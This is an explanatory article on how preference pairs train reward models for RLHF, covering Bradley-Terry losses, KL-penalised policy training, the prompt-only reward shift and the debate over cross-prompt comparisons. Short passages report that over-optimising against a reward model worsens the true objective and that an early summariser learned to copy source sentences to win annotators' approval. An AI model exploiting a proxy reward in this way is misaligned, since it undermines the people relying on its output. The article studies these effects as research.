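# Collecting preference data for reward models from paired completions

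## Reward models and the comparisons they learn from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer to it and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how highly people would rate that answer. Developers use these rewards to train language models (networks that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time), adjusting each model until its answers score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process that also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

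The human judgements behind a reward model are usually comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt and two completions and picks the better completion. The prompt is everything that both completions continue, including any earlier turns of a conversation, and each completion is a language model's answer to it. The two completions and the annotator's choice form a preference pair.

### Why people judge instead of demonstrating

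You could tell a machine what you want by writing a formula that scores its behaviour or by showing it examples. Both are more obvious than comparing pairs of its completions.

It is hard to write a formula for reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Text is no easier to score. Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites several critics who found that ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly.

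Demonstrating a task requires someone who can do it. A person cannot easily show a many-jointed, non-human body how to move, but can recognise a good movement on film. The gap is smaller for language, since people can write example answers and developers do collect them, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that training a model to raise the probability of human-written text makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it imitates the poor examples along with the good ones.

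Reinforcement learning improves a system by scoring its attempts, and it needs far too many scores for a person to provide them all. Christiano and colleagues worked with systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a network, the reward model, on a modest number of human choices and used it to score everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

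### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that produced InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The procedure starts from a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and has three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers, and the developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
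2. Reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several completions of each prompt, annotators say which they prefer, and the developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. Policy training. The fine-tuned model, which at this stage bears the name "policy", writes completions to 31,000 prompts for which nobody supplies a label. The reward model scores each completion, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards completions with higher scores. A fixed copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference policy, acts as an anchor.

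Developers can repeat the second and third stages with new completions from the improved policy. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models, though some came from policies that had already gone through the third stage.

### One preference record

Lambert contrasts a blunt and a warm answer to somebody who is panicking about a presentation. Suppose an annotator picks the warm one. With the wording changed and shortened, the record would look something like this:

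| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I'm giving a talk tomorrow and I can't stop panicking. |
| Chosen completion | That's a rotten feeling, and a common one. Run through the slides once tonight, settle on two points you want to get across, then go to bed. |
| Rejected completion | Don't worry so much. Go over the slides, sleep, and say what you know. |

The record shows which answer the annotator chose, but not why, how strongly they preferred it, or whether either answer was good. They may have liked the tone, the more specific advice or just the extra length, and the record would be the same in each case.

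### From choices to a score

Getting numbers out of such choices takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, the chance that an annotator prefers completion $y_1$ to completion $y_2$ of prompt $x$ becomes

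$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

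Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_+$ and rejected $y_-$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the warm answer 1.2 and the blunt answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1 + 0.449) = 0.69$, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the warm answer is 69%. The annotator did prefer it, so the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the annotator had chosen the blunt answer, which had a predicted probability of 31%, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$.

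Each training step then widens the gap in favour of the chosen completion. The strength of this push equals the probability the model had given to the other outcome, which was 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Confident mistakes therefore change the network most, and pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

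Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same probability and the same loss. A prompt-only shift, which adds the same number to the reward of every completion of one prompt, is therefore undetectable from the data. The zero point of the scale is also a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average reward of zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' demonstrations.

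Bradley-Terry is a rough assumption about how people choose. It implies that the chance of an "incorrect" choice approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but real annotators misread things and press the wrong button at some constant rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random. To test how well reward models predict choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, which is well above chance but well short of certainty about any single pair.

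### How a language model comes to output a number

A reward model has to process language, so developers build it from a language model. They replace the last layer, which turns an internal vector into a score for every possible next token, with a linear layer that has a single output. The network processes the prompt and completion together, and the new layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the entries in the vector at the last token. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives code for this in a few dozen lines.

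*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, whose internal vector has 1,280 entries, so the new layer needs only 1,280 weights. Those weights start at random values, while the rest keep what the language model has already learned, which is presumably why a few thousand comparisons can be enough.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast-decision models, gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that larger reward models usually generalize better. But Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

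### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, one might simply push the policy towards the highest reward it can find. Developers add a brake. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and the first term is the average reward of the completions that the policy writes. The KL divergence is the average, over those completions, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference policy does; it is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away.

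Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps completions close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted to some extent. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their annotators judged only style.

This objective has an exact solution:

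$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy's probability for each completion is the reference policy's probability times the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example, the warm answer has reward 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4. If both are equally likely under the reference policy, then at $\beta = 0.4$ the warm answer is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the blunt one under the best policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000.

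*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Rewriting the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ turns the objective for a given prompt into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If a completion has zero probability under the reference policy, $\pi^*$ will never produce it, however high its reward.

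The solution is known, but computing it directly requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible completion of the prompt, which takes a lot of computation even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to cancel $Z(x)$ and train the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, instead approaches the solution by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close it gets in an experiment where they knew the true reward. After two million sampled continuations, the policy still fell well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

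Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. It draws n completions from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Either way, the reward is only an estimate of what people would say, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that optimising too much against it eventually makes the true objective worse. Measuring this with human annotators would take a very large number of labels, so experimenters often use an existing reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the annotators to label the pairs from which smaller reward models learn. In that simulated setting, the KL penalty, meant as a safeguard, raised the score that the policy could reach on the smaller reward model at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain on the gold one.

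*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this technique, training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Such experiments are cheap and repeatable, but they directly measure how well a small network imitates a large one, not how well either imitates people.

### Where the method came from

The statistical methods used to model comparisons are much older than neural networks. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which converts the proportion of times an observer places one stimulus above another into a distance between them on a scale. His setting is close to the modern one, since a single observer compares stimuli in pairs and cannot answer "equal". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the formula named after them in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had studied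 it in the 1920s as a way to rate tournament players.

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, with Atari games and simulated robots. Their annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long and typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

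Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model. Their annotators chose the best of four continuations. On style tasks, after 5,000 such choices, people preferred the resulting model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the annotators preferred the copies to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that annotators were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

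Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the annotators more closely and using larger models. They also had annotators choose between two options instead of among four (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). With 64,832 comparisons, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained on demonstrations alone. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

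Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to nearly any prompt that users gave OpenAI's models. Annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The team noted that the model had been trained to match the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly some 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

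## Why both completions answer the same prompt

Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all asked annotators to choose among completions of one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model does not require this. A developer could show an annotator a poem that answers one prompt and a tax calculation that answers another, and ask which is better. Developers rarely collect such cross-prompt comparisons. They have good reasons, but the convention also has drawbacks, and one group of researchers argues that cross-prompt pairs would make better training data.

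### What a shared prompt holds fixed

When two completions answer different prompts, annotators have to decide for themselves whether "better" means closer to the best possible answer, more useful, or more skilful. Suppose one completion correctly names the capital of France, and another gives a proof of a hard theorem with a small gap in the last step. The first answers an easy question perfectly, but the second may be far more useful to the person who asked. Two annotators could disagree about which is better while agreeing on every fact about both texts. If both completions are proofs of the same theorem, annotators will usually prefer the same one whichever standard they use.

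Difficulty is the second thing that a shared prompt holds fixed. Write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \mu(x) + d(x,y),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the average reward of the completions that a policy writes to prompt $x$, and $d(x,y)$ is how far one completion lies above or below that average. Between two completions of one prompt the difference in reward is $d(x,y_1) - d(x,y_2)$. Between completions of two prompts it also contains $\mu(x_1) - \mu(x_2)$, so the annotator's choice partly records which question was easier. Medical researchers have the same reason for trying two treatments on the same patient when they can.

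Using the same prompt for both completions also removes some of the annotator's personal taste from the comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes an annotator $A$ who adds a personal bias $b(x,y,A)$ to the reward of each completion and picks the one with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices of a randomly drawn annotator follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If part of the bias depends only on the prompt, for example because the annotator enjoys questions about cookery, that part cancels out when the prompt is shared. If only one of the completions answered a cookery question, the annotator would be more likely to choose it.

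Finally, users supply the prompts, and training can change only how probable the policy makes each completion of a given prompt. A reward model may correctly learn that proofs are harder than naming capital cities, but the policy cannot use that information.

### The prompt-only shift

The price of the convention is the prompt-only shift, which leaves the rewards of different prompts without a common zero. Let $c(x)$ be the number added on prompt $x$, so that the shifted reward is $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two completions of the same prompt,

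$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

So $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on any set of same-prompt pairs, however large. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

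A small example shows how far wrong the scores can be while fitting the data perfectly. Two prompts, A and B, have two completions each:

| Completion | True reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt A, worse | 1 | −1 |
| Prompt B, better | 0.5 | 3 |
| Prompt B, worse | −0.5 | 2 |

The shift is −2 on prompt A and +2.5 on prompt B. The gap between each prompt's two completions is 1 in both columns, so both predict that annotators will prefer the better completion 73% of the time. Both also have a loss of 0.31 when an annotator prefers the better completion and 1.31 otherwise. But the true rewards rank both completions of A above both completions of B, and the shifted rewards rank them below. Comparing completions across prompts would distinguish the two columns, because the true rewards give an 82% chance that an annotator prefers the better completion of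 A to the better completion of B, while the shifted rewards give 5%.

Chess ratings have the same problem when two leagues never play each other. Games within each league determine the differences between its players' ratings, but adding 200 points to every rating in one league wouldn't contradict any result. A dataset with 40,000 prompts and one pair of completions for each is like 40,000 separate two-player leagues, because adding the same amount to both rewards for a prompt wouldn't contradict any preference.

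The network computes every reward with the same weights, so the 40,000 constants are related, and prompts that it represents similarly will tend to get similar ones. But nothing in the loss corrects the constants, which depend on the starting weights and on side effects of fitting the differences. Moving all rewards so that the human-written answers average zero, as Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. did, does not correct them either, because it adds the same number to every reward and leaves the differences between the prompts' constants unchanged.

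*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* studies the features inside a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The model gave the completion "I don't know" a reward of −7.19. The minus sign has no meaning, but it is meaningful that "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke both scored higher in the same test.

### Which uses of the reward survive

A reward shift that depends only on the prompt does not change which completion best-of-n sampling selects, because all n completions answer the same prompt and the shift adds the same number to each of their rewards.

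The best policy under the KL penalty is safe too. Put the shifted reward into its formula and the shift comes out as a common factor:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

If prompt A had only its two completions, and the reference policy were equally likely to produce either, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy would produce the better one 73% of the time, whichever column of the table we used. Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) relies on the same cancellation.

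Getting to that best policy is a slightly different matter, because reinforcement learning works from samples. In its simplest form it draws a completion and changes the policy's weights in the direction that makes the completion more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. Averaged over everything the policy might write, the contribution of the shift is

$$c(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

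where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. So the shift does no harm on average. In a single sample it can do a lot. If prompt A had a shift of +100, its completions would have rewards of 102 and 101, and the policy would get a large push towards whichever one it happened to write.

The usual fix is to normalise rewards within each prompt by sampling several completions and subtracting their average reward from each one's reward. The rewards 2 and 1 become 0.5 and −0.5, and so do 0 and −1. The results can then be divided by the standard deviation, which also stays the same when every reward shifts by the same amount.

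A 2026 method for training language-model agents to respect privacy never computes a score that could shift. For each group of $K$ completions of one prompt, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) rates every pair on a scale from −2 to +2 and gives each completion its average margin over the other $K-1$. If those margins were differences between underlying rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with average $\bar r$, the result would be

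$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

which is normalisation within a prompt up to a constant factor.

The shifts can cause errors when someone compares rewards between prompts. Suppose a developer shows users an answer only if its reward exceeds 0.75. With the true rewards in the table, both answers to A pass and both answers to B fail. With the shifted rewards, which fit the comparisons equally well, these results are reversed. Keeping the half of a dataset with the highest rewards leads to the same reversal. Such a filter may select for prompts instead of good answers, and could discard a whole subject because its prompts happened to get low shifts. Comparing average rewards has the same problem when the prompts differ. The shifts cancel if two policies are compared on the same set of prompts, but if the average reward of a chatbot's answers rises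 from one month to the next, its users may simply have asked different questions.

This is a problem because developers want to find prompts on which every completion is bad, and a threshold is the natural way to do so. A threshold on raw scores may still work tolerably if the network's shifts are small, but same-prompt accuracy is no evidence that they are.

If each prompt has a reference answer, such as one written by a person, subtracting that answer's reward removes the shift and gives $r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a threshold on this difference corresponds to a preference rate, and a threshold of zero keeps the completions that an annotator would prefer to the reference answer at least half the time. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* similarly filters a dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs, keeping the 2,000 with the largest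 difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected completion.

### Conversations and partly written solutions

In a conversation, the prompt gets longer with each turn. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets a wrong one and complains, and an annotator then compares two possible replies to the complaint. The reward shift can now depend on the whole history, including the wrong formula. The comparison teaches the reward model which reply to the annoyed user is better, but not how much better the conversation would have been with a correct formula in the first place. To teach that, the annotator has to compare two replies to the original request.

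Two replies to the same last message, such as "And what about row 7?", may form a cross-prompt pair, because the prompt also includes the earlier conversation, which can differ.

The same applies to partly written solutions, where the mistake is easier to make. An annotator might see the first four steps of an eight-step mathematical solution and compare two versions of the fifth. The prompt is then the problem plus those four steps. If the third step has a sign error, both versions may lead to a wrong answer, but the annotator still picks the neater one and the reward model learns to score it above the other. Such data doesn't prevent the model from scoring a neat fifth step after a mistake higher than a clumsy one after correct work.

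A search procedure that keeps several partial solutions to one problem and extends the one with the highest score compares rewards between different prefixes, but the training pairs only compared completions of the same prefix. The developer can fix this by having annotators judge each pair of partial solutions as wholes, with only the problem in common. The problem then becomes the prompt, and any remaining shift in the rewards is the same for every partial solution to it, so the shift doesn't affect which one the search extends.

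### The argument for comparing across prompts

Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model works best when a few players meet many times. As an example, they cite a public ranking of chatbots in which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In a reward model's training data, by contrast, each completion typically appears in one comparison, so $N$ completions come with only $N/2$ results, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes a number of results that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$.

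A reward model still works because it predicts each score from an embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model represents the prompt and completion together, rather than estimating each score separately. What it learns from one pair has to carry over to others, including pairs from other prompts. Once a developer relies on this generalization, Sun and colleagues see "no inherent advantages in restricting comparisons to responses from the same prompt". They repeat the conclusion in the conference version of the paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025).

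They also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. The prompt-only shift can remain, because the guarantee concerns the average error over the kinds of pair that annotators compare. If both completions in every pair answer the same prompt, the theorem covers only differences within prompts, and each prompt may still have its own constant.

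They also require more of the reward model than the policy needs. They want it to be "order consistent", meaning that it ranks any two completions as the true reward does, whether or not the two answer the same prompt. Cross-prompt data help with that. But best-of-n sampling needs the right order only within each prompt, and a reward model can get that order right however it ranks the prompts themselves.

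Their stronger argument is that labels should be more accurate when the two completions answer different prompts. People find it hard to choose between two things of nearly equal quality, so Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label rises with the gap in true reward, $\Delta$. In their main example this chance is $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $k$ measures the annotator's skill. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) At $k = 0$ the labels are coin flips, and they approach perfect accuracy as $k$ grows. Completions of different prompts differ more in quality than two completions that one policy writes to the same prompt, which tend to be about equally good.

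To put numbers on this, the paper assumes that the rewards of a policy's completions to one prompt follow a Gaussian distribution. The share of correct labels then depends only on $k^2$ times the variance. The paper gives 67.5% when that product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 4. These figures are right if the variance is that of the difference between the two rewards, but the paper defines it as the variance of a single reward. The difference between two independent draws has twice that variance, so the paper's formula gives about 72.5% and 82.8%. Accuracy rises with variance under either definition.

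Suppose $k = 1$, rewards within each prompt have variance 1, and average rewards across prompts also have variance 1. The difference in reward between two completions of the same prompt then has variance 2, and annotators label 72.5% of pairs correctly. If the completions come from two random prompts, the variance rises to 4 and annotators label 77.8% correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that pairing across prompts increases accuracy for any reward distribution that is symmetric with a single peak and has the same shape for every prompt, provided that accuracy rises with the reward gap at a diminishing rate.

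More correct labels do not necessarily mean more useful ones, however. A grandmaster will beat a beginner nearly every time, and the result adds almost nothing to what anyone knew about either. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, make this point with Fisher information, a standard measure of how tightly data pin down unknown quantities. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $\Phi$, one comparison contributes

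$$(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2)(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2)^\top\, p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first completion wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match, about 0.20 when the rewards differ by 1 and under 0.05 when they differ by 3. On this measure the larger gaps of cross-prompt pairs count against them.

The other factor, the feature difference $\Phi_1 - \Phi_2$, favours comparisons across prompts. Two completions of the same prompt share many features, so the difference is often small. It is exactly zero for any feature that depends only on the prompt, which is another form of the prompt-only shift. Completions of different prompts differ in more ways, so each comparison can provide information about more weights, though some of those weights concern only the prompt and are of no use to the policy. We can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger in practice.

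### A test with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues ran the experiment with six base models. Three were open models (Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion). The other three were the same models after fine-tuning on demonstrations written by GPT-4. The prompts came from two collections published by Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, each with a little over 40,000 training prompts. Each base model generated ten completions for every training prompt and 500 for every test prompt.

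Gold reward models stood in for the annotators, with deliberate errors at skill $k = 1$. They labelled pairs of random completions of one prompt in the ordinary condition, and pairs of random prompt-and-completion combinations from the whole dataset in the cross-prompt condition. Each condition had 40,000 labelled pairs. The researchers trained a small Bradley-Terry network and two kinds of classifier on these pairs, then used each one to pick the best of 500 completions for every test prompt. They measured success by how much the gold reward of the picked completions improved.

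The models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better, and the paper describes the improvement as substantial. The result held for both collections, all six base models and all three training methods. Further runs on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, also showed an improvement.

Picking the best of 500 completions means comparing answers to the same prompt, so a shift in score that depends only on the prompt can't change which one is picked. The cross-prompt models' advantage therefore can't come from learning which prompts are easy. They had become better at telling apart completions of the same prompt, although they had hardly ever seen such pairs in training.

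To find out why, the researchers used the gold model to rank the ten completions of each prompt, then built two artificial datasets from the rankings. One kept the two middle-ranked completions, which are nearly equal in quality. The other kept the top and the bottom. With the middle pairs, reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons often failed to improve the gold reward, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. With the extreme pairs, most of that advantage disappeared, though cross-prompt comparisons did no visible harm. Across all settings, cross-prompt comparisons helped more when the average gap within same-prompt pairs was smaller.

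Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could build either dataset without already having a good reward model. The result is still practical because ordinary random pairs had gaps close to those of the middle pairs. A developer who draws two completions at random may therefore be paying for many comparisons that are nearly too close to judge.

Shen and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used the reward model to choose which pairs to label next. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten completions each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs if both completions must share a prompt and millions if they need not. They tested eight selection rules, each applied to 20,000 random candidate pairs, and in most cases cross-prompt labels led to faster learning. The rule that gained most picks the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict with the current reward model. This fits the Fisher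 information argument, since such a rule can find completions that differ in many features but are still evenly matched. The researchers measured success by best-of-500 sampling and by how well the reward model ranked the 500 completions of each test prompt. Shifting rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt affects neither measure. Gold reward models again supplied the labels.

### Whether people could make these judgements

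In both studies, the annotator was a network that gives each prompt-completion pair a single score, so comparing completions across prompts only takes a subtraction. A human annotator would have to read and understand two prompts instead of one, and find a meaning of "better" that applies to both a poem and a tax calculation.

The simulation omits this difference because it assumes that accuracy depends only on the gap in reward, which makes a cross-prompt pair exactly as easy to judge as a same-prompt pair with the same gap. In the Gaussian example above, crossing prompts raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.8%. If confusion about the question made annotators guess at random on just one in five cross-prompt judgements, accuracy would fall to about 72.2%, eliminating the gain in label quality. Annotators' preferences for some topics over others would reduce accuracy further.

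The meaning of the simulated labels is also somewhat uncertain. A gold reward model trained on same-prompt pairs, as most reward models are, has score shifts that depend only on the prompt and that its training never corrected. These shifts may partly explain why it ranks an answer to one prompt above an answer to another. The labels are therefore "correct" only in the sense that they agree with the gold model. Because the gold model also scored the final test, the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have agreed with the labels or the test scores. The reward models being tested were also unusually simple, since they were small networks that used fixed embeddings. A full language model trained on the same pairs might get more out of same-prompt comparisons.

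In an appendix, Shen and colleagues consider whether people can in practice compare completions of different prompts. They argue that if a single scalar reward underlies human choices, every completion has a value on the same scale and people can compare any two. They point out that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning hardly alters which answers are helpful, so at least some cross-prompt pairs are clearly comparable. But they concede that the reward might change abruptly from one prompt to another, in which case lessons from one would not transfer to the other.

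The first part of this reply assumes that human judgements lie on one scale across prompts, which is the point in question. Same-prompt data cannot show this, because they fit equally well with a separate scale for each prompt. The example of the single changed word is more persuasive, but it only supports comparisons between prompts for nearly the same thing.

Relative preference optimization, introduced earlier by Yin and colleagues (2024), trains the policy without a separate reward model and contrasts completions of similar prompts as well as identical ones. According to Sun and colleagues, it weights these contrasts by similarity in the embedding space. Shen and colleagues count it as empirical support for comparing completions across prompts. But it was designed as a training method, and Sun and colleagues note that it does not address how best to spend an annotation budget, so it does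 not resolve the doubt about human judges.

For now, the safer lesson from these experiments is more about widening the gap between paired completions than about using different prompts. Cross-prompt pairs helped most where completions of the same prompt were too alike, and helped little where they already differed. A developer can make completions of the same prompt more varied without asking anyone to compare answers to unrelated prompts. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba's Qwen team generated completions for its reward model's training data using Qwen models of several sizes and several sampling strategies, on the grounds that more varied completions are easier to annotate and make for a better reward model.

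## Choices, rankings and ratings

The labels described so far record only which of two completions an annotator chose. Annotators can also call a tie, grade how much better the winner is, put several completions in order, or score each completion on its own. For the two replies to the panicking speaker, with a third reply added for the ranking, the labels might look like this:

| Form of judgement | Possible label |
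|---|---|
| Forced choice | The warm answer is better |
| Choice with ties | No difference |
| Graded preference | The warm answer is slightly better |
| Ranking | Warm first, third reply second, blunt last |
| Rating | Warm 4 out of 5, blunt 3 out of 5 |

Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that developers usually train on relative judgements and often keep ratings as metadata. Graded preferences are also usually numbers, for example from 1 for "A is much better" to 5 for "B is much better", but each number compares two completions. A 3 on that scale is a tie, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator has to prefer one completion.

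Ratings seem to give more information than choices, because two unequal ratings imply a choice but not the reverse, and only ratings can record that both answers are terrible. The argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently.

### Personal scales

Suppose a strict annotator scores two completions 3 and 2 out of 5. A lenient annotator gives 5 and 4 to two other completions that match the first two in quality. If a developer pools the four scores and trains a reward model to predict them, the model learns to score the lenient annotator's worse completion (4) above the strict annotator's better one (3). The problem is worse when different annotators score two completions of the same prompt, because the order within the prompt can also be wrong. This happens if the strict annotator gives the better completion 3 and the lenient annotator gives the worse one 4.

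If the two annotators had compared the completions directly, both would have chosen the better one. A lenient annotator adds the same amount to both ratings, so the leniency cancels from the difference, just as the prompt-only shift does. Squeezing every score into the range from 3 to 4 also leaves an annotator's choice unchanged, as long as better completions still get higher scores.

A developer could instead subtract each annotator's average rating, which turns one annotator's ratings of 3 and 2 and another's ratings of 5 and 4 into the same pair, 0.5 and −0.5. This works if the annotators saw equally good completions. If one annotator happened to receive better completions, that annotator would look lenient, and the correction would remove a real difference in quality.

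Unlike same-prompt comparisons, ratings put answers to different prompts on a common scale, even if people use that scale unevenly. A pass-or-fail label is the coarsest such rating.

Language models can also differ from people in how they use a rating scale. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo rate the same completions from 1 to 7. People gave a large share of the completions a 7, while the model gave a 7 to fewer than 5% and mostly chose 5 or 6. Pooling the two sets of ratings would cause the same problem as pooling those of a strict and a lenient annotator.

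### Ranking several completions

Ranking $K$ completions gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four completions and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine completions to collect comparisons faster. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators chose only the best of four, which gives three of the six comparisons and leaves the order of the other three completions unknown.

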